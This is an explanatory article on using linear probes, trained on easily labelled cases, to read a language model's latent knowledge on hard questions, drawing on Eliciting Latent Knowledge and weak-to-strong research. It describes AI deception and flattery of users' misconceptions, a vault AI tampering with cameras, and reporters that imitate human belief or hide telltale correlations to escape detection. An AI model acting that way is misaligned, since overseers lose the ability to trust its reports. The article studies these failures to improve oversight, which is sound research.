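# Probes trained on easy cases as a way to extend human judgement to hard ones

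## The supervision problem and the idea of reading answers from inside the model

A probe is a small classifier whose input is an AI model's internal numbers instead of the text the model writes. Since the early 2020s, researchers have asked whether a probe trained only on questions people can answer reliably will also be correct on questions they cannot answer. The idea comes from work on supervising AI systems whose output is too difficult for people to check. People would label the cases they can judge well, and the probe would use the model's own information about the world to classify the cases they cannot.

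### Where human labels run out

Developers train the language models behind chat assistants in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Post-training then turns it into an assistant by training it towards answers that people wrote as examples or rated highly. Where a program can check an answer, developers can use the result of that check instead of a human judgement.

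When no program can check a model's answers, the result of training is only as good as the people who rate them. A rater who cannot tell a right answer from a persuasive wrong one will reward both. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained on erroneous human labels did worse than the pretrained models they started from, and others in which training on human ratings made models more convincing but not more accurate. Hiring more raters does little to help if most of them make the same mistake, because a majority vote preserves it.

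Difficulty alone does not create the problem, as a recent case from mathematics shows. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Nobody needs to read it, because a computer can check every step of an argument written in Lean. A small program called the kernel tests the steps against basic logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel can be trusted because programmers have written versions of it in several languages,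 and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. A day after the release, the communities around Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, had run several such checkers and certified the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their joint statement.

People only had to judge whether the theorem at the end of all those lines really is the Riemann hypothesis, and machines checked the rest. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can define a complicated statement, give it the famous name and prove that instead. But Mathlib already contains a version of the hypothesis that its maintainers have vetted.

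Suppose a company asks a team of AI systems whether its next model would secretly work against its operators, and they deliver a long report concluding that the risk is low. No kernel can check that report. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why people would judge it badly. First, researchers cannot put the model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they measure stand-ins, such as its honesty on tests. Someone then has to decide how strongly a good result on a stand-in supports the conclusion that the model is safe. Second, the pieces of evidence overlap. Ten reassuring experiments that share one assumption may be worth little more than a single experiment, and there is no formula for how much to discount them. In most sciences, repeated trials eventually expose such misjudgements, but here the trial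 that exposes one could be the release of a dangerous system.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), place tasks on a scale from "crisp", where experts can verify success, to "fuzzy", where clear criteria are missing. Fuzziness alone is harmless, since people can reliably recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to write down how. Supervision fails when a task lacks clear criteria and human judgement of it is also systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies for such tasks. One is to improve the human signal, for example by splitting a task into parts that people can judge. The other is to train on easier tasks and rely on the result to generalise. Training a probe on easy cases also relies on generalisation, but it is the probe, a small classifier, that has to generalise, while the model itself stays unchanged.

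### What a model can hold without reporting it

This approach makes sense only if the model contains the answer. "World knowledge" here means information about the world outside the text in front of the model, such as who married whom, which company made a certain engine, or whether a camera is showing what is really in the room. A model learns a great deal of this in pretraining because it helps with prediction. Saying that the model "knows" such a fact means that its internal computation carries information that can be used to tell right answers from wrong ones, and makes no claim about consciousness.

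Latent knowledge is information that a model contains internally, whether or not its output reports it. The phrase comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which illustrates it with a security system that guards a diamond. An AI model predicts what the room's camera will show after a series of actions. Some of those actions tamper with the camera, so that the footage still shows a diamond after a thief has taken it. If the model predicts this footage correctly, it must contain the information that the camera will no longer show the real room, but its output shows only a safe diamond.

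Language models can also fail to state a fact they hold for more ordinary reasons. A text predictor imitates its sources, so when most writers on a subject repeat a mistake, the best prediction repeats it too. Post-training can also make a model more inclined to agree with users. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) note in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* that assistants tend to go along with a user's misconceptions, probably because their training relied too heavily on human feedback. Finally, a model writes its answer piece by piece, so a likely first word can lead it away from an answer that it gives a higher probability overall.

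How large is the gap? Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the question into a measurement. For a given question they collect many candidate answers, some correct and some not, and score every candidate. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that way of scoring, is

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all correct–incorrect pairs).

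With two correct and five incorrect candidates there are ten pairs, and if the correct answer scores higher in eight of them, K is 0.8. The definition works for any score, so K can be used to compare external scores with internal ones. An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to its output, such as the probability of writing the answer, or of writing "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score comes from a linear classifier that reads the model's intermediate computation.

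Gekhman and colleagues ran this on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each, on three open models of seven to nine billion parameters. The internal score gave a higher K than every external score on all three. The average relative gap was 40%, but it ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma, so the gap in one model is a poor guide to the gap in another. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The experiment is good evidence that the information is in the model. But the classifier was trained with correct labels on about 2,000 other questions about the same four relations, so the experiment does not test whether labels on easy questions would be enough to find that information.

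### Activations, probes and AUROC

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from the previous ones and mixes in information from elsewhere in the text. By the middle of the stack, the numbers at the last word of a sentence can therefore reflect what the whole sentence says. The numbers that the layers compute are the model's activations. One of the models in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) has seven billion parameters and computes 3,584 activations for each token at each of its 28 layers.

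A linear probe is about the simplest thing one can do with such a list. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₃₅₈₄a₃₅₈₄ + b

Here the a's are the activations at one token of one layer, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights so that examples with one label score high and examples with the other score low. Each text is a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. The weights define a direction, and the score measures how far along it the point lies. If true and false statements separate along this direction, researchers call it a truth direction.

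The probe is useful because it is simple. With only a few thousand weights, it has very little room to store facts about history or chemistry. When it sorts unfamiliar statements correctly, the model must already have done most of the computation.

The usual measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Wu and Wei trained probes on up to a million labelled true and false statements. Their larger type of probe, which reads all layers at every token, reached an AUROC of about 0.82 on a model with half a billion parameters and about 0.94 on one with 72 billion. Both figures are for new statements of the same sort as the training statements. AUROC measures only ranking, so a user who needs a yes or no still has to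 choose a cut-off.

### The proposal in four steps

The statements Wu and Wei used are a convenient example, although Wu and Wei did not split them into easy and hard in their experiments. Suppose a team wants to sort claims about who served in which armed force.

1. **Label easy cases.** The team collects claims about well-documented people and looks each one up. "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" gets the label "true", and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps" at the end gets "false". Claims that the labellers cannot settle stay out. What remains is the easy set.

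2. **Record activations.** The team runs every labelled claim through the model and saves the 3,584 activations at the last token of one chosen layer. The model does not have to write anything, so its habits of answering do not enter directly.

3. **Fit a probe.** A standard statistical procedure, logistic regression, finds weights that give the true claims high scores and the false ones low scores. The model itself does not change.

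4. **Score hard cases.** The team takes claims of the same form about people whose service records no labeller can find. This is the hard set. Traces of the facts may still have reached the model from scattered documents in its training data. The team runs these claims through the model, applies the weights from step 3, and reads a high score as "true".

Steps 1 to 3 are routine, and the team can test them by holding back some of its labelled claims. It can't test step 4 this way because it has no verified answers for the hard cases. Performing well on hard cases after training only on correctly labelled easy ones is called easy-to-hard generalisation. Mallen and colleagues see this as the main difficulty of the approach, because the probe must find patterns that still hold on questions whose answers nobody can verify. The probe's weights might track what the model itself represents as true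 (which Christiano and colleagues call a "direct translator") or what a human judge would believe (a "human simulator"), and both give the same labels on the easy set. AISI's research agenda *Interpretability* still lists a version of this problem, which is that probes meant to find a model's beliefs may instead find its representation of what the user believes.

Mallen and colleagues point out that the probe can be useful even if it is only as accurate as the human annotators and the model's own answers, provided that it gets different cases wrong.

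The label in the four steps does not have to be "true". Wu and Wei fitted the same probes to labels for harm and for breaches of content policy. One of their pairs matches a harmful request about printing passable twenty-pound notes at home with a nearly identical but harmless request about stage money. In their policy data, a piece of content appears twice, once with a rule that it breaks and once with a rule that it does not. The label could also be "safe" or "well argued". A team could collect short arguments whose flaws any careful reader can find, along with sound ones of the same length, fit a probe to the difference, and then use it to score the long safety report that nobody can judge. This assumes more than the military service example, which needed the model to hold only a record of an event. The model would have to hold something like a standard of good argument, and the short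 arguments would have to be enough to distinguish that standard from everything else that separates good writing from bad.

### Origins of the approach

Christiano, Cotra and Xu published their report in December 2021 at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on keeping advanced AI systems aligned with human intentions. They describe training on easy questions, in the hope of honest answers to hard ones, as the natural first approach, and then look for ways it could fail. They considered training an extra output attached to the model to answer questions, not yet a linear probe. ARC summed up the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

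A year later, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, searched a model's activations for truth without using human labels. That December, Collin Burns also wrote a post on how he saw this work fitting into a plan for aligning models that know more than people do. Later experiments followed up both ideas, using labels on easy cases and using no labels. Mallen and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers in certain contexts and checked whether probes could still recover the right ones. Burns and others studied weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's flawed labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, again including Burns, returned to training without human labels in *Unsupervised Elicitation*.

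By October 2026, Wu and Wei were calling probes a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time, mostly for harms and falsehoods that people already know how to label.

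## Five conditions for transfer from easy to hard cases

A probe fitted to claims about well-documented soldiers will sort claims about obscure ones correctly if five conditions hold.

1. **The model represents the answer to the hard question.** Its activations carry information about whether this particular person served in the Navy.
2. **A simple probe can read it.** A weighted sum of the activations is enough to extract the answer.
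3. **The model encodes easy and hard answers in the same way.** The direction that separates true from false claims about famous soldiers also separates them for unknown ones.
4. **The easy labels single out that encoding from its rivals.** No other property in the activations, such as how many people would believe the claim, matches the labels as well as truth does.
5. **The human concept has a definite answer in the hard domain.** "Served in the Navy" has to mean something definite for, say, a civilian who repaired engines aboard a warship.

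A team can test the first two conditions on held-out easy claims. It can't run this test on hard claims, so it needs reasons to believe that all five hold for them.

### Whether the answer is there to be read

Gekhman and colleagues' classifiers picked out right answers that the models never wrote in 1,000 attempts. That is good evidence for the first two conditions where somebody already knows the answer. Where nobody does, the argument rests on prediction. Christiano and colleagues count it as strong evidence that a model knows a fact if some feature of its computation reliably tracks the fact and improves its predictions. A model that correctly predicts footage from a tampered camera meets this standard. But if a fact left no trace in the training data, representing it would never have improved a prediction, so there is no reason to expect it in the activations.

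A forum post, *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), uses similar reasoning to argue for a performance ceiling. If imperfect labels work by drawing out what a model learned in pretraining, they can draw out at most roughly the best of what the pretraining data contained, which in many fields is top human performance. The post acknowledges that a network's own way of generalising might let it exceed this ceiling. Probes have a further limit because they read activations from a single pass over a claim. Those activations may not contain an answer that the model could work out at length.

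*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when a capable model must have a counterpart to a human concept, however differently it divides up the world. The theorem concerns two agents, here a person and a model, who assign the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observations with its own hidden variable, which accounts for everything they have in common, so that they are independent given its value. The person's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the model's, whatever variable the model uses, if and only if the person's variable can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

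Temperature in a gas at equilibrium is an example. Any one region is enough to determine it, and once it is known, the details of one region carry no further information about a distant one. To prove the result, note that any variable that makes the two observations independent must contain whatever both reveal, so the model's variable must contain it. Conversely, the model could use X₁ as its hidden variable, so a guarantee that covers every possible model requires the person's concept to be computable from X₁. By the same argument, the concept must also be computable from X₂.

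The theorem allows for errors that are small on average. If cameras nearly always show the real room, each stretch of footage nearly determines where the diamond is. The average error is then small even if the concept fails completely in the rare cases of tampering, which are the cases the probe is meant for.

The theorem also places no limit on how complicated the function may be, but a linear probe can compute only a weighted sum. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the gap with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes by fixed rules. They imagine a model that tracks individual cells and people who see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block. These people speak of objects such as "D", which moves diagonally. To find a D, a translator has to search the grid for an exact pattern of cells, and no weighted sum over the raw cells can detect that pattern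 wherever it appears. A linear probe would work only if the model had already computed something like "there is a D here". Language models are a more favourable case, because they learn from text that people wrote using human concepts.

### One direction for easy and hard answers

A model could represent truth along one direction for easy claims and along another for hard ones. A probe trained on either kind would then work on that kind and fail on the other. Several experiments have found something close to this. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes fitted to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, transferred to three other question sets with average scores between 0.39 and 0.66, although each of those sets had a readable signal of its own. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports probes that, in some early layers, rank simple facts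 almost perfectly and their negated versions almost exactly backwards. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), signals of factual correctness did not carry over to arithmetic word problems. Other transfers succeed. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes with a baseline that uses only the wording, and on the step from comparing numbers to checking Spanish translations, the probes reach 0.97 against the baseline's 0.49. These experiments changed the subject or the form of the statement, and a shift from easy to hard questions of one form might disrupt the probes less. Still, the failed transfers show that the third condition can fail while the first two hold.

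### The diamond vault and its two reporters

In their report, Christiano and colleagues consider what can still go wrong if the first three conditions hold perfectly. They attach a second output, the reporter, to the model that predicts the vault's camera footage. The reporter draws on the same internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. To build the easy set, they let a weak AI run the vault. Its plans are simple enough for people to follow, and anyone can see when it tampers with a camera.

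To make its argument precise, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that the model and the people both reason with networks of variables linked by probabilities. The people's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The model's network might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A direct translator searches those points for the diamond and reports the matching human value. A human simulator instead works out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted footage.

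On the easy set, people who watch the footage reach the right conclusions, so the two reporters give the same answer to every question. Both fit the labels perfectly, and adding more labels of the same kind does not help tell them apart. But if a stronger AI swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the labellers have made any systematic mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better than the direct translator does, because it reproduces those mistakes.

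The natural remedy is to add cases where an observer would be fooled but somebody knows the answer. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who runs the vault, tries to deceive the people watching, and then supplies the labels. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera, and the operator exploits number 9 while the observers check only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates these observers gets the case wrong, but one that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred, gets it right. The second reporter still fails when an AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows. Giving the operator AI assistants extends what people can label, but a reporter can imitate the assisted person too. Each step removes some bad reporters but leaves those that match the best human judgement available.

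The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another remedy, which came from a contest for new proposals. It uses pairs of worlds with identical footage, one with a safe diamond and one with a hacked camera. A human simulator has to give the same answer for both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter's answers can differ for reasons unrelated to the diamond, so the reward needs a further check.

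### Which reporter training would favour

When several reporters fit the labels equally well, the training method determines which one is learned. Christiano and colleagues consider several reasons to expect training to favour the direct translator, and several ways to make it do so. They reject each as soon as they can describe one coherent situation in which it fails, so their counterexamples show that failure is possible but not how common it would be.

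The first condition is that the direct translator is simpler than the human simulator. A human simulator needs a complete account of how people reason, while a direct translator only needs to locate each human concept in the model's network. But the translator grows with the model. If people think in terms of solid objects and the model represents the world as atoms, or as the fields beneath the atoms, every extra layer makes the translation longer. The account of human reasoning stays the same size, so at some point the human simulator becomes simpler.

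Speed looks more promising. A human simulator has to reason through the footage again for each question, whereas a direct translator reuses conclusions the model has already reached. This saving could grow as models do more of the reasoning, but it matters only if the training questions are hard enough that shortcuts in the simulated human reasoning produce wrong answers. Questions that people find easy are therefore poorly suited to this strategy. Christiano and colleagues still regard it as the most promising of the basic strategies and leave open whether a clever choice of data could make it work.

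They also consider rewarding reporters that read early stages of the model's computation. The model has to work out where the diamond is before it can work out what the camera will show, so a direct translator could answer sooner. Their counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is still undecided. The model can therefore work out what people will believe before it can work out whether the diamond is safe.

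Another idea is to penalise reporters that work with too many models, because a direct translator works with only one model while a human simulator works with any model that predicts footage. However, a human simulator could escape the penalty by checking that it is attached to the expected model and producing nonsense if it isn't. This check is easy to add if the model is simple to describe.

The last idea is to look for odd patterns across many answers. Suppose that a harmless-looking action gives the vault's AI a 49% chance of fooling the camera, but people don't understand the action and put the chance at 1%. They also give the vault a 1% chance of stopping the robber. The model predicts that the diamond will look safe about half the time. A person who sees it looking safe considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so a human simulator reports each in about 25% of cases.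 It reports both in only 0.5% of cases, though they would coincide in about 6% if they were independent. A direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a defence in 1%, without this correlation. The suspicious correlation could therefore expose the human simulator. But a reporter could learn to predict which correlations people can check and adjust its answers to hide them. Christiano and colleagues think their argument here is far from conclusive.

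A linear probe is much smaller than the reporters in these arguments. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* describes the human simulator as one example of a reporter that learns to reason for itself instead of reading the model. A probe with a few thousand weights is too small to reason about camera footage, so it can become a human simulator only by reusing a representation of human belief that the model has already built. Christiano and colleagues discuss this kind of reuse in an appendix but set it aside, because they thought a reporter that models people by itself was the harder and more general problem. Reuse is easy for a probe, since predicting what people write requires a good model of what they believe. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* warns that a strong model will copy its teacher more readily if the pretraining data contained plenty of the teacher's output, and humans, the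 teachers in this case, produced most of that data.

Simplicity and speed then no longer distinguish truth from human belief, because each takes one direction, with the same number of weights and a single multiplication. The remaining difference is how strongly the model encodes each.

### A worked example with two features

Reduce the activations to two numbers. Let t be the truth of a claim and h what people believe about it, each +1 or −1, and let the activations be

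(b·t, a·h)

so that b and a measure how strongly the model encodes truth and belief. A difference-in-means probe takes the average activations of the true claims, subtracts the average of the false ones, and uses the result as its weights. If people are right about every easy case, then t = h throughout. The true claims average (b, a), the false ones average (−b, −a), and half the difference is (b, a). The probe's score for any claim is

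score = b²t + a²h

On the easy cases this equals t(b² + a²), which always has the correct sign. On a hard case where people are wrong, h = −t and the score becomes

score = t(b² − a²)

With b = 1 and a = 0.5, this equals 0.75t, and the probe is right every time. If a is 2 instead, it equals −3t, and the probe is wrong every time. The probe's accuracy on the easy cases is 100% for both values of a.

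Now let people be wrong about a share p of the true training claims and the same share of the false ones, and suppose the team has nevertheless obtained the correct labels. In these cases belief points the other way, so the weights become (b, a(1 − 2p)), and the score on a disputed hard case is

score = t(b² − a²(1 − 2p))

For b = 1 and a = 2, the sign is correct only when 1 − 2p is less than 0.25, so p must be greater than 0.375.

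| Belief strength a (b = 1) | Disputed share p | Accuracy on training cases | Score of a true claim that people disbelieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% | +0.75 (right) |
| 2 | 0 | 100% | −3 (wrong) |
| 2 | 0.2 | 80% | −1.4 (wrong) |
| 2 | 0.4 | 100% | +0.2 (right) |

The third row shows a second benefit of disputed cases. With 20% of them in the training data, the probe still follows belief, but it now makes visible mistakes on cases whose answers the team knows.

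The threshold of 0.375 applies to the difference-in-means probe. In this noiseless example, logistic regression without a penalty on large weights would learn the truth feature from a single correctly labelled disputed case, because only that feature fits every label. Real activations are noisy and training usually limits the weights, so the number of disputed cases needed in practice lies between one and the number implied by the 0.375 threshold. When p = 0, nothing in the data separates the two features, so changing the method does not help. Logistic regression that starts from zero weights then points in the same direction, (b, a), as the difference-in-means probe.

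Wrong labels have the opposite effect. If the team labels the disputed share p of the training cases by what people believe, the probe's score on a disputed hard case is t(b²(1 − 2p) − a²). The probe with a = 0.5, which was always right with correct labels, is wrong on these cases once p exceeds 0.375.

### Transfer of a latent concept

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which a strong model provably does better than the flawed labels used to train it. Its method updates the model itself, without a probe, but its assumptions closely match several of the five conditions.

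In their theory a strong model is a mixture of K latent concepts, such as different personas. A question is a list of numbers x, and each concept k answers it with its own vector βₖ:

answer = βₖ·x + noise, with concept k chosen with probability αₖ

The aim is for the model to answer from one desired concept, k\*. The only labels come from a weak teacher that has the right concept but executes it badly, using a distorted vector βʷ in place of the correct one. In the running example, the concept is talking like a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model Falcon-7B answers in fluent pirate speak but names John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

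Training directly on such labels has a limit. Let η be the strength with which training holds the model to its original behaviour. The expected error is then at least

ε_w²/(1 + η)² + η²ε_s²/(1 + η)² + η(1 − αₖ\*)(1 − βₖ\*·βʷ)/(1 + η)²

where ε_w² is the squared bias of the weak teacher and ε_s² that of the original strong model. With η = 0 the model inherits all of the teacher's bias, and with a very large η it keeps all of its own. No value in between removes both, however many labels there are.

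Somerstep and colleagues therefore put some of the weak examples into the strong model's prompt, have it answer the remaining training questions again, and train it on the new answers. The examples show the strong model which concept is wanted, and it uses its own ability to answer. In the theory, the error from picking the wrong concept shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, and it shrinks faster when the teacher's vector overlaps more with the right one. In the Billy the Kid example, GPT-3.5 named Paul Newman in pirate speech, as intended. In a test on TruthfulQA questions, with Llama 2 7B as the teacher and GPT-4o-mini as the student, this method scored 7.3 out of 10 for content and 8.0 for style. Passing the labels through an intermediate model scored 3.8 for content and 8.4 for style.

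The proof depends on three assumptions. The first is that the strong model already has the desired concept, which is the same as the first condition. The second is that training and test questions come from the same distribution, so the theory does not cover transfer from easy to hard questions. The third is that the concept vectors are at right angles to one another and the teacher's vector has no overlap with any wrong concept. This last assumption excludes the case of a human simulator, because if "what people believe" is one of the model's concepts, labels that contain people's mistakes give the teacher's vector some overlap with it.

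Clean labels on easy questions do not solve the problem either. The model weighs each concept by its starting probability αₖ and by how well it fits the examples. If truth and human belief give the same answer to every easy question, they fit equally well, so adding more examples does not change their relative weight. The starting probabilities play the same role here as a and b in the two-feature example.

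### Whether the question has an answer

Even a perfect reading of the model is no use if the human concept doesn't settle the hard case. Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to "narrow" questions, whose answers would be unambiguous to anyone who understood the situation. For example, a model might think in terms of constantly changing fields and have no notion of a lasting object. Asked whether this is the chair someone sat in a minute ago, it should still answer yes if nothing has happened to the chair. If somebody has swapped the chair for an identical one, then something has clearly happened to it, whatever one thinks about the identity of chairs. Questions about miasma, the bad air once blamed for disease, are harder to answer because the concept is too poorly defined to settle many cases. Christiano and colleagues think narrow questions may be enough for safety, because something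 has already gone wrong once it is debatable whether people are alive and well.

The forum discussion *Implications of automated ontology identification* challenges the idea that labels on factual questions could extend a concept safely. It considers a method that takes any easy set and returns a reporter that never outputs yes when the answer is no and always settles at least one case outside the set. Repeatedly adding the newly settled cases to the set and rerunning the method seems to settle every question, including those whose answer depends on what people value, even though the original labels contained only facts. The discussion concludes that such a method probably cannot exist, but acknowledges that it has no formal proof.

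One commenter pointed out that the process could run forever without covering everything, for instance by accepting the same texts with one more space at the end each time. Others objected that labels a reporter generates for itself add no information to the original ones. The authors replied that the original labels might already determine far more than anyone has computed from them, so that each round works out another part. On either view, a team that adds a probe's confident predictions to its training set gains no new evidence about what the human concept means.

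Their most telling example is a surgical plan that would turn a pet dog into its own mirror image. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve because its body could not use any food on Earth. A labeller who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would call the dog healthy. A mirror-image diamond in a vault, by contrast, would still be a diamond. The geometric change is the same in both cases, but it matters only for the dog because people want different things from dogs and diamonds.

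A commenter suggested letting the reporter answer "ambiguous" and carrying out only plans that get a clear yes. A linear probe can't answer "ambiguous". It gives the mirror-image dog a score like any other case, and that score may be high. A score near the cut-off doesn't reliably indicate ambiguity, because a clear question can also get one when the model has little information about it. Labels such as "safe" or "well argued" are more prone to this problem than service records. Before training on them, a team can give several people all the facts of a few unusual cases and see whether they agree. If they still disagree, the hard set contains questions with no correct score.

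## Choosing what to train on: clean easy labels, flawed hard labels or none

Once a team knows that its question has an answer, it must decide which cases to label, if any. In the military service example, it could look up well-documented people and leave out everyone else. It could also ask labellers to guess about the obscure people, though many guesses would be wrong. Or it could collect no labels and search for the set of answers that the model scores as most coherent. Researchers have tried all three, but more often by updating the model than by fitting a probe, so some of their results are only a rough guide to what would happen with a frozen model.

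### Clean labels on easy cases

The case for easy labels rests largely on experiments by Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They tested whether a model trained on easy questions does as well on hard ones as a model trained on hard questions. They used four public datasets: school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), high-school and college science questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, yes-or-no trivia from StrategyQA, and school arithmetic problems from GSM8K.

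The study used seven measures of hardness. Six reflect human difficulty: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required (from remembering up to evaluating), question length, answer length, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is how little probability smaller models give to the right answer. On ARC, grades 3 to 5 counted as easy and grade 8 as hard. On GSM8K, easy problems took two or three steps and hard ones six to eleven.

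Hase and colleagues trained in three ways. They put eight or ten solved examples in the model's prompt, they fine-tuned a small set of added weights (a method called QLoRA), or they fitted a linear probe to frozen activations. For the probe, the model read each question once with every answer option. The probe scored the activations at the last token, taken from the middle and final layers together, and the option with the highest score became the prediction. To compare easy with hard training data, they defined

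supervision gap recovered = (E − U) ÷ (H − U)

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions: E after training on easy data, H after training on hard data, and U with no training examples. A value of 1 means that easy labels were as useful as hard ones, and 0 means that they were no better than none. The values for Llama 2 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, with examples in the prompt, were:

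| Collection and measure | Hard test questions | Gap recovered | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school grade | 1,588 | 0.96 ± 0.10 | 0.86 to 1.06 |
| ARC, expert rating | 1,588 | 0.98 ± 0.36 | 0.62 to 1.34 |
| ARC, kind of thinking | 1,588 | 1.00 ± 0.20 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| MMLU, high school to college | 603 | 0.97 ± 0.59 | 0.38 to 1.56 |
| StrategyQA, reasoning steps | 427 | 0.72 ± 0.93 | −0.21 to 1.65 |
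| GSM8K, reasoning steps | 333 | 0.79 ± 0.60 | 0.19 to 1.39 |

The first row supports a strong conclusion, because even at the bottom of its range, labels from grades 3 to 5 gave 86% of the benefit of labels from grade 8. On GSM8K, easy labels clearly helped, but they may have given anywhere from a fifth of the benefit of hard labels to all of it. The StrategyQA range includes zero, so easy labels may have been useless there, but they may also have been better than hard ones. The paper calls its results statistically significant, but its p-value for both StrategyQA and MMLU is 0.079, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

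The ranges are wide partly because the test sets are small and partly because the formula divides by H − U. If labels of any kind add only a few points of accuracy, a small error in the accuracies becomes a large error in the ratio. The StrategyQA figure over questions of every difficulty is 0.87 ± 0.32, but fewer than a fifth of those questions are hard.

Hase and colleagues also tested whether the examples had taught the model only the answer format. For MMLU and StrategyQA, they tried trivial examples in the same format, such as a question about the colour of the sky on a sunny day. Accuracy still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so format does not fully explain the results.

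None of the figures in the table comes from a probe. Hase and colleagues report that the recovered share stayed high across collections for prompting and QLoRA, but they don't include probes in that statement. They did use probes to study labelling costs and errors. When a hard label cost twice as much as an easy one, a probe trained on easy questions usually did better on hard questions than a probe trained on hard questions with the same budget. When labellers made twice as many mistakes on hard questions, easy labels gave the better probe on MMLU once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Such error rates are realistic, since people with or working towards a doctorate get up to 40% of some specialised physics problems wrong.

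The benefit shrinks as the difference in difficulty between easy and hard examples grows. On college science questions, examples from grade 8 recovered 74% of the gap and examples from grade 3 recovered 57%. Results on chess were much less favourable. In OpenAI's 2023 paper *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (which shares its title with the forum post on performance ceilings), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4-family models on chess puzzles. Each puzzle had an Elo rating, which measures difficulty by how often people of known strength solve it. Models trained on puzzles rated below a cut-off between 800 and 1,300 often improved on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2,000, they did no better than the same models without this training, and sometimes slightly worse. Training a probe can't damage a model's play, but the probe can still learn a pattern that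 holds only for easy puzzles.

Later work has also made the original result look less general. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the answers of thousands of language models to rank the questions in six datasets by difficulty. They found that neither easy nor hard training data consistently improved results across the full range of difficulty, and they recommend a mixture. When training probes on synthetic data, varying coverage may matter more than varying difficulty (*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, 2026).

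Clean easy labels are therefore the natural first choice when a team can verify cases fairly close to the hard ones. For example, a probe that will judge claims about ships' cooks is better trained on a set that includes claims about the few cooks whose records survive than on claims about famous generals alone.

### What counts as easy

For a training set, "easy" should mean that people label the case correctly. School grade, length and number of steps are only proxies for this. Hase and colleagues found that their measures of difficulty correlated weakly with one another, although accuracy fell as difficulty rose on nearly all of them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues had GPT-4 pick the easier question from each of many pairs. The resulting ranking agreed fairly well with human ratings in mathematics, but GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, even when the extra text gave small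 models useful context.

Counting steps is no more reliable as a measure of difficulty. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) posed the same scheduling problem in ordinary language, as a graph and as Python code. Each version needs the same calculation, the longest path through the steps. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters reached only about 50% accuracy on the ordinary-language version after training on it, while training on graphs or code gave high accuracy on those forms. Models that did well on one form did not reliably do well on another.

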